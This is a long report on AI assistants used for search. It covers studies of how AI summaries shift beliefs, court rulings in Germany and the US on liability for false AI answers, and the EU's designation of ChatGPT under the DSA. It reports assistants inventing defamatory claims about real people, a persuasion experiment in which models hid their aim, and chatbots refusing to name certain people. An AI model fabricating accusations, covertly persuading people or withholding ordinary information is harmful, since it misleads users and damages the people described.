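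Citations might make people more confident in an answer without making them check it. Ceron and colleagues cite research in which users trusted an assistant's answers more when it had searched the web. If most users never open the links, they are trusting answers because sources are listed, without knowing what those sources contain.

Newer figures for search as a whole are harder to interpret. UCLA Anderson Review reports an analysis in which as many as 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click through to a website. In Pew's data from a year earlier, about two thirds of searches ended with no click on a result, but the two analyses use different definitions, so they can't establish a trend. The effect also seems to vary between websites. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), which studied Wikipedia, contrasts its results with research that found overviews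 had increased engagement on Reddit, one of the sites the overviews cite most.

### What a slanted answer does to beliefs

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested whether people adopt the slant of an AI summary they see. They showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that emphasised benefits, some had one that emphasised harms, and some had none.

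Summaries about benefits moved readers' attitudes towards the summary by 0.25 standard deviations compared with people who saw no summary, and summaries about harms moved them by 0.27. Summaries about harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, by a little over 0.2 standard deviations, while summaries about benefits had no significant effect on either. Moving a summary from the middle of the page to the top made a small further difference to attitudes, but not to intentions or policy support.

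This is much closer to ordinary search than a debate with a chatbot is, because participants only had to read a page. But the researchers deliberately made the summaries one-sided, and a real overview may cover both sides. They also compared the summaries with no summary, so a one-sided paragraph by a journalist might have had the same effect.

*Hidden Persuaders* (2024) studied the political leanings that models already have. American voters talked to a model about Joe Biden and Donald Trump and then said how much they felt it had influenced them, while a control group answered five political questions instead. The experiments with sponsored e-books showed that people are poor judges of such influence. The control group also had no search engine, so the study could not show whether ordinary search results would have changed minds as much.

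### Models told to persuade

The largest experiments on AI and political opinion used models instructed to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities, involved nearly 77,000 people in the UK and 91,000 conversations, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* adds that the study covered 19 models and more than 700 political issues.

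Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a percentage scale before and after talking to a model. The model argued for a position the researchers chose, using one of eight strategies. Conversations lasted an average of seven turns and nine minutes. Talking to GPT-4o changed opinions by 2.9 percentage points (41%) more than reading a fixed message written by AI. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points (52%). These figures work out to a shift of about 7 points from a message and about 10 from a conversation.

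*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) extended this from opinions to behaviour. Its models tried to persuade participants to sign real UK petitions, under instructions not to reveal that aim. A control group talked to a model about a neutral subject, such as recycling.

These studies differ from ordinary search use because the researchers told the models which side to take. An assistant answering our voter normally has no such instruction. People also don't usually go to assistants for a political argument. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 64.7% of 248,935 political messages from users sought information or an explanation, and most of the rest asked for help with writing or documents.

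Like the ranking experiments of 2015, the persuasion experiments show what a company or a government could do if it wanted to move opinion. They don't show what current assistants do by default. A warning can offer some protection. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested this by showing a general warning to randomly chosen participants before they talked to a model that tried to persuade them. The result fits the earlier finding that people resist more when they know in advance that a chatbot will try to persuade them.

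### Whether assistants inform people as well as search does

The most direct evidence against the worry about beliefs also comes from AISI. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) began with a survey of 2,499 UK adults just after the July 2024 general election. About 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information on politics or current affairs, though only 9% named chatbots when asked where they got political information.

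The researchers then ran a randomised trial with 1,147 other people. Participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19, researched two of the four issues, and rated the statements again. For the research, 584 participants used an assistant (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral) and 563 used a search engine.

Doing research made people better at telling true statements from false ones, and using an assistant made almost no difference to that improvement. In the statistical model, research widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26, and using an assistant changed that effect by only 0.02. People who used an assistant took slightly less time, averaging 17.9 minutes compared with 19.8 for those who didn't.

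The title's "as effectively" is a little too strong, though. The best estimate is no difference, but the trial did not rule out a difference that the researchers would have considered meaningful. They had decided beforehand to treat a difference of up to 0.05 in either direction as negligible, and the 95% interval ran from −0.09 to 0.13. The data are therefore compatible with assistants being anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective.

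The trial also measured political opinions. People who researched an issue with an assistant moved towards progressive views on it, but people who used a search engine moved by nearly the same amount. Without the search group, the shift among assistant users would have looked like evidence of a biased model.

In further trials with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic did not significantly change its effect on beliefs. Luettgau and colleagues mainly measured belief in factual statements in these trials, while the large persuasion study, which this result seems to contradict, measured agreement with the side the model argued for. The persuasive model in the trials also argued for a randomly chosen side with each person, so opposite effects could cancel out in the average.

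The closest thing to a replication from 2026 is *Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller study. The researchers randomly assigned 194 people to a search engine or a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini and had them research a debated topic, such as whether to ban bottled water. They had predicted that chatbot users would learn fewer new arguments and reason less critically, but they found no significant difference in either. With about 97 people per group, however, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a small disadvantage.

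Yu and colleagues also cite a much larger set of experiments by Melumad and Yun, which had 10,462 participants and found that people who learned from AI summaries developed shallower knowledge than those who used web search. Both this and the AISI result could be right, because someone can learn from a summary that a claim about immigration is false without being able to explain why.

Many real questions ask for more than isolated facts. Ceron and colleagues classified 60% of information-seeking queries as analytical, meaning they called for comparison, interpretation or advice. The models they tested gave more unsafe and unfair answers to these than to factual queries, and adding web search did not consistently help. A trial that asks people to rate true and false statements covers only factual questions, which assistants seem to handle best.

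### How to tell the assistant's influence from the user's

Suppose researchers find that people who use assistants are more in favour of closing Mill Lane library than people who use search engines. The difference might come from the kind of people who choose assistants, the questions they ask, or the answers they read. Researchers can account for the first by randomly assigning people to use an assistant or a search engine, but to separate the effects of the questions from those of the answers, they need to vary both.

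In this invented example, the numbers are average support for closing the library, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | People read a ranked list | People read a written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions people write for a search engine | 54 | 57 |
| Questions people write for an assistant | 55 | 60 |

If people asked their own questions, search engine users would end up at 54 and assistant users at 60. With the questions held constant, shaping by the written answer accounts for 3 of those 6 points if people ask search-engine questions and 5 if they ask assistant questions. The remaining 3 points or 1 point come from the change in how the questions are worded.

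The user chose the question's wording, but the assistant may have encouraged it, as it did in Sharma and colleagues' experiment. It would be unfair to call the result a slanted answer, but wrong to say the product had nothing to do with it. The user is entirely responsible for the question's effect only if they would have asked it in the same words anywhere.

A good experiment would give people from the same population the same questions and randomly assign them to see either a ranked list or a written answer based on the same pages. Other participants would write their own questions, so that researchers could measure changes in wording. The researchers would record which sources people opened and test their beliefs immediately and again some weeks later. The later test matters because beliefs formed from a written answer may fade faster or more slowly than those formed from reading several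 web pages. The persuasion study found that conversations can change attitudes durably, but the studies comparing assistants with search measured beliefs only in the same sitting.

Follow-up questions make it harder to isolate the effect of an assistant's answers. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that randomly assigning people to a conversation identifies the effect of being assigned to it, but not necessarily the effect of what was said. In its example, a therapist and an internet troll who are both assigned to an uncivil chatbot would have very different conversations, and whatever made the conversations different could also affect their opinions. Researchers could isolate the effect of the written answer by allowing only one question, but the test would then be less like real use.

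Such an experiment would also need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. An effect that small would be hard to notice in any one person but could matter in a close election if millions of voters used the same assistant.

None of the experiments so far has all these features, but Agarwal and Sen's comes close. Their extension randomly assigns people to see either a list of results alone or the same list with an AI Overview above it, for searches they would have made anyway. Testing these people a few weeks later on what they believe about the subjects they searched for would connect the evidence on clicks to the evidence on beliefs.

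## Whose words an AI answer is in law

Suppose the voter reads that one of the independents paid a fine for dumping waste, and the claim is false. The candidate can sue the local newspaper if it made the mistake, but if the assistant did, she has to sue the developer, which will reply that it only passed on what others had published. European and American law both protect intermediaries that can truthfully say this, but they use different tests to decide whether it is true.

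### The European test

The DSA protects three kinds of service from liability for other people's content. A mere conduit, such as a broadband provider, transmits information without selecting or changing it. A caching service keeps temporary copies to speed up transmission. A hosting service stores material for its users and keeps its protection if it removes illegal material promptly after learning of it.

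An assistant that writes its own sentences can't be a mere conduit or a cache, because both must leave the information unaltered. That leaves the hosting exemption, which the EU's Court of Justice has limited to services with a neutral role. In *Google France* (2010), trade mark owners including Louis Vuitton objected that Google let sellers of imitations buy their brand names as advertising keywords. The Court held that the exemption could protect Google if its role was "merely technical, automatic and passive", so that it had no knowledge of the ads or control over them. Google could still qualify if it took payment, but might not if it helped to write the ads. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court added that a marketplace stops being neutral when it helps sellers to present or promote particular offers.

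A service can still do a good deal automatically. In a 2021 case about YouTube, the Court held that indexing and recommending videos did not in itself make the company's role active. But the DSA's preamble excludes information that the provider supplies itself, so a court first has to decide whose information an AI answer contains. According to SKW Schwarz, German courts no longer treat a service as a neutral intermediary if people would understand the AI's output as the provider's own statement. (ChatGPT's classification as a search engine under the DSA brings regulatory duties but does not answer this question.)

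### The American test

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". It defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A website and its user can therefore both be content providers of the same sentence, and Section 230 then doesn't protect the website for that sentence.

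Courts usually distinguish development from ordinary editing by asking whether the service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. The leading case, decided in 2008, concerned Roommates.com, which matched people looking for shared housing. The site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to filter its listings. A federal appeals court held that the site had helped to develop the allegedly discriminatory content. The court protected the site from liability for what users wrote in an open comment box, because the site had only supplied the box. Under this test, a website can correct the spelling in a libel and stay protected, but it loses protection if it makes a statement libelous by changing "she did not pay a fine" to "she did pay a fine".

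The American test does not require neutrality. Eric Goldman points out in his blog post *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026) that the law protects conduits and web hosts equally. In another post, *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon*, he objects to courts that describe the law as protecting only "conduits", and calls "neutral tools" an oxymoron. An American website operator can promote a post it knows is false and still be protected if someone else wrote it. In the EU, an operator's knowledge can end its protection.

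Section 230's two authors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that it does not cover generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, but neither view binds a court.

### The autocomplete ruling of 2013

German judges faced an early version of the problem when a businessman found that Google's autocomplete added "Scientology" and "fraud" to his name. Germany's Federal Court of Justice found that the suggestions did more than reflect what other people had searched for, because Google's own program processed those searches and formed the combinations. It held that Google was in principle responsible for its suggestions, but had to act only after learning that one of them might be unlawful.

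In 2018 the same court was more lenient about ordinary search results, requiring a search engine to act only after a specific complaint about an obvious violation. It reasoned that people can't use the web without search engines, and that a duty to check every page in advance would threaten the search engines' existence. When AI Overviews arrived, Google had reason to hope that German judges would treat them like search results.

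### The Munich judgment

The Munich case began with a search on 20 January 2026 for a publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. According to the overview, the business was known for dubious practices, lured customers into subscription traps and often changed its name to avoid identification. A second overview, six days later, also included a claim about unexpected bills for "Premium Gold" packages after supposed phone calls.

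The publisher and its subsidiary complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the companies to an online form, which they filled in. A similar overview appeared on 10 February, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

LG München I's *Endurteil v. 28.05.2026* (2026) treats Google as directly responsible for the overviews, not merely as a contributor to someone else's wrong. The publishers wanted an order to stop the claims, and German law does not require proof of fault for such an order.

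The judges relied partly on the form of the text, which, unlike a list of links, included a "yes" answer, material arranged under headings and advice. They gave more weight to the invented connection between the publishers and other companies. Only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms, so the judges attributed the statements to Google.

They then explained why the rulings of 2013 and 2018 did not help. Google can't easily check facts on other people's websites, but it can compare its own text with the pages behind it. An autocomplete suggestion is part of a question, whereas an overview gives an answer. Overviews also aren't essential the way search engines are, since people can find their way around the web with links alone. Finally, the websites had never made the connection, so the publishers could not sue them for it. If Google had to correct only obvious violations, the publishers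 might have had no remedy against anyone.

The last argument is the most persuasive because it doesn't depend on how the overview looked or what readers thought of it. The argument from wording is weaker by itself, since an accurate summary also uses new words. But the judges applied it to more than the invented connection. Some of the other claims, such as the one about unanswered letters, may have come from customer reviews. The court still held Google responsible for them, because Google had turned the reviews into its own assertions and could not show that they were true.

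The publishers lost on some points. The court refused to ban a claim that they worked with a debt-collection company, because the publishers had not shown it to be false. It also rejected their complaint about the phrase "selling subscriptions in a dubious manner", saying that neither overview contained it. That looks like a mistake, because the first overview, as reproduced in the judgment, ends with almost exactly those words.

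Google argued at the hearing that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but said that users' ability to disprove a statement does not usually excuse whoever made it. German law already holds newspapers liable for a front-page statement that is complete in itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The judges applied the same rule to the overview, whose text did not indicate that it might be unreliable. They also noted that overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

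LG München I accepted that Google could invoke the German constitution's protection of free expression but gave its interest little weight. The court reasoned that the text came from an algorithm rather than anyone's conviction, that the service was mainly a business activity, and that an opinion based on false facts deserved less protection. It therefore held Google responsible as an author but gave it little of an author's freedom. These positions are largely consistent, because a company can be responsible for what its machine produces even if nobody there meant it.

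The judgment is a temporary injunction, which the court granted in urgent proceedings based on sworn statements and documents, without a full trial. Each breach can cost Google up to €250,000, and the court declined to limit the ban to Germany. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported on 12 June that the ruling was not yet final and that Google said it would appeal.

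The court refused Google the DSA's hosting protection, but said the DSA lets judges order a service to stop an infringement even when that protection applies. The refusal would matter more if the publishers claimed damages. The finding that the words were Google's already mattered under Germany's own rules, because it meant Google could not wait for an obvious violation before acting.

### Berlin and Aachen

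Four days later, in the perfume case, LG Berlin II's *Urteil vom 01.06.2026* (2026) described AI answers as merely a new format for search results. The judges thought that a reasonably attentive user would recognise an AI answer as a summary of other people's pages, even without an explicit reference to them. They also found that Google had no influence over which sources the AI used. That finding is hard to reconcile with the fact that, in AI search, the developer designs the system that writes the queries and ranks the pages.

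The two courts differ more in how they describe the technology than in what they decided. The Berlin court had to decide a question of trade mark law, namely whether Google was using the perfume brands in its own commercial communication. It cited *Google France* on that question, not on the neutral role.

Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two rulings, finds the Berlin approach closer to how AI search works in practice. It doubts that writing up search results as sentences should automatically make them the provider's own. It also suggests that the duty to check an answer after a complaint, set out in the Munich ruling, may matter more to companies than the finding about authorship.

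A case in Aachen tested that duty. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, describes a false biography of a doctor that AI Mode, Google's conversational search, produced when his name was typed with the German word for suspension from work. It attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment disputes that belonged to another former professor. The doctor complained on 28 August 2026, but Google declined to act and did nothing after a lawyer's letter either. On 24 September the court banned the statements.

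The Aachen judges followed the Munich ruling but also stressed that Google knew about the mistake. They said that if Google had run the doctor's objections through its own AI, it would have found that the claims were false. Perhaps it would have, but a model that confuses two professors might also accept a false denial from a person who really had been convicted, so someone would still need to check the evidence.

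Courts may also ask how much the user contributed. LG München I's *Endurteil v. 11.11.2025* (2025), a copyright ruling that is under appeal, held a language model's operators liable for its infringing outputs because they controlled how the model produced them. A user who provoked the output could become responsible instead, but a simple prompt would not be enough. A search for a company's name plus a word suggested by Google's autocomplete is a very simple prompt.

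### Three American lawsuits

The American cases are better known than the German ones but have settled less about authorship. *Walters v. OpenAI* arose after the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT in 2023 about a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. ChatGPT made up a complaint accusing Mark Walters, a radio host unconnected to the case, of embezzling the group's money. Riehl soon established that the accusation was false and never published it.

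In May 2025 a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, given the warnings he had seen and what he already knew. It also held that Walters had not shown negligence, actual malice, or any harm for which he could recover money. Public figures must prove actual malice, which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. OpenAI had not based its request for judgment on Section 230, and the court did not rule on it. A company with other good defences has little reason to risk a bad precedent on Section 230.

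Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025. It alleges that an AI Overview included a false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company, and that this claim did not appear in the pages cited for it. Unlike Walters, the company claims to have lost business. The parties first fought over whether a state or federal court should hear the case, a question that does not affect Section 230 or whose words the overview contained.

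Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware over statements by its AI products, including Bard, the predecessor of Gemini. His *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Google spread "radioactive lies" about him for nearly two years. The alleged lies included false accusations of sexual assault, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

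On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of Delaware Superior Court denied Google's motion to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. She said the case might eventually raise new questions about AI, but that this stage depended on ordinary defamation precedents. She did not decide whether Google had defamed Starbuck, because a judge at this stage asks only whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim. The Claims Journal account does not mention Section 230 or suggest that she ruled on whether it covers AI answers.

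Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its AI, and says he learned this from the chatbot. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, calls this a "sensational" theory for proving actual malice. Adams declined to rule it out before the parties had exchanged evidence. The theory seems weak, because a chatbot that invents crimes can just as easily invent an explanation for doing so. Google's internal records would be much better evidence than the chatbot's answers.

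### Three false answers

The two tests are easier to compare if the false sentence about the candidate comes about in three different ways:

| What the assistant writes | What is on the web | European test | American test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The *Gazette* reports that she "paid a fine for dumping waste". | The *Gazette* published this, and it is false. | Probably treated like a search result until someone complains | Protected, even after a complaint |
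| Her waste company paid a fine for dumping. | One true article says she owns a waste company. Another says that a different company paid a fine. | The developer's own content, if courts follow Munich | Probably not protected |
| She paid a fine for dumping waste. | Nothing | The developer's own content | Very probably not protected |

Hosting doesn't describe the first row well even in Europe, because the *Gazette* never asked the developer to store its article. German courts could reach much the same result through their rule for search results. German and American law would differ more if the assistant stated the false claim as fact without mentioning the *Gazette*. Under the Munich court's treatment of the customer reviews, the developer would be making the claim itself. An American court might still protect the developer, because the newspaper supplied everything that made the sentence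 defamatory.

The second row resembles the Munich and Wolf River cases. The sentence is defamatory because of a connection that appears in neither article, so the developer's system made the kind of contribution that the material-contribution test requires. The best precedent for the developer is *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016). Google had shown an extract in which words about indecency with a child, from one legal case, came just before Colin O'Kroley's name, from another. The court protected Google, even though the extract's accurate text created a false impression. But an ellipsis separated the two passages, and anyone who opened the page could see that they were unrelated. An assistant that writes "her waste company" leaves no such separation and states the connection itself.

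If the assistant invented the claim, there is no other content provider, so the developer loses its immunity. The candidate still has to win her case, and the outcome could differ sharply between countries. A German court could order the developer to stop repeating the claim without finding fault, perhaps within weeks, as happened in Aachen. An American candidate would normally count as a public figure, so to win damages she would have to prove actual malice by a company whose staff may never have seen the sentence. Her case would be stronger if the assistant kept repeating the claim after she had complained and sent proof.

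### Whether warnings should count

The Georgia court gave OpenAI's warnings considerable weight, while the Munich court thought a reader's ability to check made no difference. Different facts explain part of the disagreement. ChatGPT's accusation against Walters appeared in a chat with one journalist, who had seen the warnings and had the real court documents. The AI overviews in the Munich case appeared to anyone who searched for the company, with no warning in the text.

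A warning can affect how a reasonable reader understands an answer. An assistant that says "I found no source for this, and I may be confusing two people" has asserted much less than one that says "yes". But a standard notice that AI can make mistakes applies equally to an election date and an accusation of fraud, so it doesn't help the reader decide which to doubt. A newspaper could not escape liability by printing a similar notice at the top of every page.

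Warnings also protect the reader more than the person described. If 10,000 people see the false sentence and a warning persuades nine in ten to withhold judgement, 1,000 still believe it. Techdirt points out that an invented claim is especially hard to check because it has no source. A reader would have to open every cited page and notice that none mentions a fine.

Courts could reasonably give some weight to a specific warning next to a doubtful claim and very little to a general one. This would reward developers for telling users how well the sources support each sentence.

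### Silence about named people

Critics of liability predict that it will make AI assistants stop discussing named people, and this has already happened on a small scale. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT said he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had helped to expose it. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped responding whenever it was about to write his name or the names of several other people. That protected Hood from another false accusation, but it also left local voters unable to ask ChatGPT about their mayor.

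Once a search engine removes a link, it stays removed, but an assistant writes a new answer each time and can repeat the same falsehood in different words. The Munich court found that a risk of repetition remained even though the overviews had changed, because Google could not rule out that the claims would return. Blocking a name is tempting because it is the easiest way to be certain they won't, although Google's later overviews did distinguish the publisher from the dubious companies.

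The pressure is stronger if developers are liable from the moment an answer appears, because every question about a named person then carries some risk. If the duty to check begins only with a complaint, they can answer freely and investigate only the disputed sentences. The Munich court did not decide when the duty begins, because the publishers had complained.

A problem with a complaint-based rule is that guilty people can complain too. If the fine is real and the candidate denies it, someone at the company has to examine the evidence, and deleting the sentence is cheaper. Checking only whether the cited pages support the sentence would be quicker, and it would have caught the invented connection in Munich. But it would let an assistant repeat a false newspaper story as fact, and it would not have satisfied the Munich judges, who wanted proof of the damaging claims that might have come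 from reviews.

Attribution might reduce the conflict. An answer such as "The *Gazette* reports that she paid a fine, which she denies" gives the voter the available information, identifies someone she can sue if the report is false, and is much closer to the kind of answer both legal systems protect.

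## What duties regulators place on AI assistants that people use for search

A candidate can sue if an AI assistant falsely says she paid a fine, but not if it leaves her out of every answer. A voter can't sue over a summary that gives one party most of the space. Omissions and imbalances like these rarely involve a single false sentence, and they affect many people slightly, so governments give companies duties they must meet before anyone complains. The most detailed set of these duties will soon apply to ChatGPT.

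### ChatGPT becomes a search engine in EU law

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (VLOSE) under the DSA. Previously, only Google Search and Bing had this designation (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*).

Article 3(j) of the DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service where people can enter a query on any subject and search, in principle, all websites. It must return "results in any format" that contain related information, according to the text quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The results don't have to be a list of links, so a paragraph about six candidates qualifies. The words "in principle" allow for pages that a search engine can't reach. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) reports that even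 Google indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages.

The European Commission's published reasoning is two sentences long. It says that ChatGPT responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", which makes it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. The Commission's list of designated services, updated on 6 November, still marked the full decision as not yet available.

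The threshold for a very large online search engine (VLOSE) is 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function, up about a third from the 120.4 million it gave for the six months to September 2025. Google Search has 364 million and Bing has 119 million. The companies supply these figures, and the Commission publishes them without endorsing the method. According to PYMNTS, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company's figure covers only the use of ChatGPT for search.

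OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Some press reports gave earlier deadlines, with Rijo giving the end of December and Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, the end of November. Designation depends on size, so it doesn't mean OpenAI has done anything wrong.

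### What OpenAI has to do

OpenAI already had to follow the DSA's general rules for search engines. It must now also assess the "systemic risks" of ChatGPT's design and use. The Commission's examples include illegal content and harm to minors, fundamental rights and elections. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that the DSA names media pluralism, so the assessment should cover how ChatGPT chooses and cites its sources.

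For our voter's ward, a serious assessment would test whether ChatGPT leaves out independents more often than party candidates, how often it describes the wrong ward, and how often it cites the local newspaper. The DSA doesn't specify how much of an answer should cover an independent, so OpenAI has to choose a benchmark.

If OpenAI finds a problem, it must take measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". It could have the model search for every candidate by name, or it could make ChatGPT refuse election questions, which would be easier. But fundamental rights in the EU include the freedom to receive information, so OpenAI would also have to assess the harm refusals do.

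An independent auditor will check OpenAI's compliance every year, and the company needs a compliance department separate from its other operations. It must also give researchers data, and Vermeulen and Lemoine describe two routes. Vetted researchers can request data for studies of systemic risks, and other researchers, including those at nonprofits, have a right to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. That right is less useful here than on a social network, because most ChatGPT answers are visible only to the user who asked.

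Giving vetted researchers access to company data could fill the largest gap in audits of AI search. With a record of every page ChatGPT retrieved, they could tell whether the search or the model caused a slant in its answers. The German nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking clicks from news sites. Conversation records contain people's questions about their health and debts, so researchers will need safeguards, and some requests for access will be hard to grant.

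OpenAI must publish a searchable repository of its ads, showing who paid for each one, how the advertiser targeted it and how many people it reached. A researcher could use it to look for lenders that aim their ads at people in financial trouble.

The duties apply whether or not a court would treat ChatGPT's answers as OpenAI's own words, but they fit some views of the assistant better than others:

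| Duty | View it fits best | Main cost | State influence over answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Editor: the company's choices affect elections and the press | Repeated tests in many countries and languages | Some, because officials can press a company to look at particular risks |
| Mitigation | Editor | Changes to the product, and useful answers lost if the company is too cautious | The most, because officials judge whether the changes are enough |
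| Annual audit | Any of the three | Auditors' fees and staff time | Little |
| Data for researchers | Editor | Secure access, and some risk to users' privacy | Little, because researchers can't change the answers |
| Ad repository | Adviser: users should be able to find out who pays | A database that OpenAI has to keep up to date | Almost none |

Estimates of the total cost vary widely. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) cites $150 million from the research arm of CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, and €260 million a year from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. Both figures are for a large platform, not an AI assistant. Spread over ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users, the higher estimate is about €1.63 per user a year. A service that had just reached 45 million users would pay €5.78 per user. The 45 million threshold protects start-ups from these costs,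 but a company that has just crossed it is at a disadvantage against Google.

The concern about state influence is most serious for mitigation. The Commission can fine OpenAI up to 6% of its global annual revenue, and harm to "electoral processes" could mean many things. Officials don't have to order a particular answer if the company can guess which answers they would like. The Commission is also a political body, not only the enforcer. Verfassungsblog suggests that the EU consider independent oversight, mainly because pressure from the United States could weaken enforcement. Independent oversight would also make it harder for the Commission to favour answers that suit it.

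Enforcement so far gives this concern only limited support. The Commission designated Google Search and Bing in April 2023, and its list shows only requests for information since then. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, but CyberInsider reports that the fine was for the site's verification design, ad repository and data access for researchers, not for the opinions people posted there. The Commission has, however, acted around an election, ordering TikTok in December 2024 to preserve data in connection with Romania's elections and opening formal proceedings against the company 12 days later.

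### Listing the candidates or discussing whom to vote for

The designation leaves open which conversations the duties cover. Drawing on a Politico report, Stan (2026) writes in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the DSA should now apply when a voter asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not apply if the voter goes on to discuss whom to vote for.

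The two requests can be part of one conversation. Our voter might read about the six candidates and then type, "I care most about buses. Who should I vote for?" ChatGPT could search again, reuse the pages it had already read, or answer from training. The voter might not notice the difference, and the advice could affect the vote more than the list did. If the duties applied only when the model searched, OpenAI would have a small incentive to make it search less, though this would make many answers worse.

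Vermeulen and Lemoine think the duties could cover the second request. They accept that a designation can cover only part of an app, since the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging. But a VLOSE must also assess risks from its "related systems", and they think the chat function could count as one.

This reading makes practical sense because a language model writes both kinds of answer. An assessment that covered how ChatGPT finds pages but not how it writes about them would miss much of its influence. The European Commission's announcement modestly supports this reading, since it mentions powers to investigate "any related system" where applicable. But the phrase could mean only the systems that serve the search function, such as the software that ranks pages. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that even on a narrow reading, the Commission could examine how ChatGPT's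 training and ranking affect the answers that do use search.

Six months before the designation, Lorente and Gardhouse of the think tank The Future Society had gone further, arguing that ChatGPT is a search engine even when it answers from what it learned in training, because the user still asks an open question and gets information that came largely from the web. They cite research suggesting that a model retrieves some facts from its internal numbers in a way that resembles looking them up in an index.

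Their argument is strong for answers that use search, where the Commission reached the same conclusion. It is weaker for answers that a model gives from its training alone. Article 3(j) describes searches of websites, and a model that isn't searching can't find a candidate's page that went up yesterday. If answering open questions with information from many sources were enough, a large encyclopaedia would come close to being a search engine too.

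Lorente and Gardhouse also argued that ChatGPT is partly an online platform, the DSA's category for services that store users' content and make it public at their request. Paying users can create custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with added instructions and documents, and offer them to anyone with an account. If a local party published one called "Ward Voting Guide" and instructed it to praise the party's candidate, OpenAI would be hosting something much like a misleading post on a social network. They therefore wanted OpenAI to assess ChatGPT's risks as a platform as well as a search engine. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people use custom GPTs, so it is unclear whether these alone would reach the 45 million threshold.

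Stan objects to the platform label because it carries safe harbour, which assumes that users supply the content. Calling ChatGPT a platform would therefore imply that its answers are someone else's material. Lorente and Gardhouse avoid most of this problem by conceding that the answers don't meet the DSA's definition of hosted content. They rely only on the prompts and custom GPTs that users supply. On that basis, OpenAI might have some protection for a leaflet the party had uploaded, but not for a false sentence the model wrote about a rival. A company could still argue in court that the label covers more than this, so any future platform designation should state exactly which parts of the service it covers.

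The duties that apply to an AI answer also depend on where it appears. The Commission has indicated that the DSA can cover a large AI model "integrated into another service" that it has already designated, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. An AI Overview about the ward would therefore fall under Google Search's existing duties, while a separate assistant with 40 million EU users could give the same answer without any VLOSE duties. Çetin and colleagues object to treating assistants with similar roles differently depending on whether they are part of a search engine or stand alone. They point out that the EU's AI Act deals mainly with a product's safety before release, whereas the DSA deals with services in operation. They want regulators to combine the two for AI search wherever it appears.

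### Duties to competitors

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) protects businesses that depend on or compete with very large services. It calls the companies that run these services "gatekeepers", a narrower use of the word than usual. Google has been a gatekeeper since September 2023. OpenAI is not one, but it benefits from some of the duties Google owes its competitors.

Google has more data than any competitor on what people search for and which results they click. The DMA requires it to share this data in anonymised form. In a decision of 16 July 2026, the European Commission set out how Google must do this and confirmed that AI chatbots with a search function can receive the data, according to its *Alphabet specification proceedings*. On the same day, it specified how Google must open 11 Android features that matter to competing AI services.

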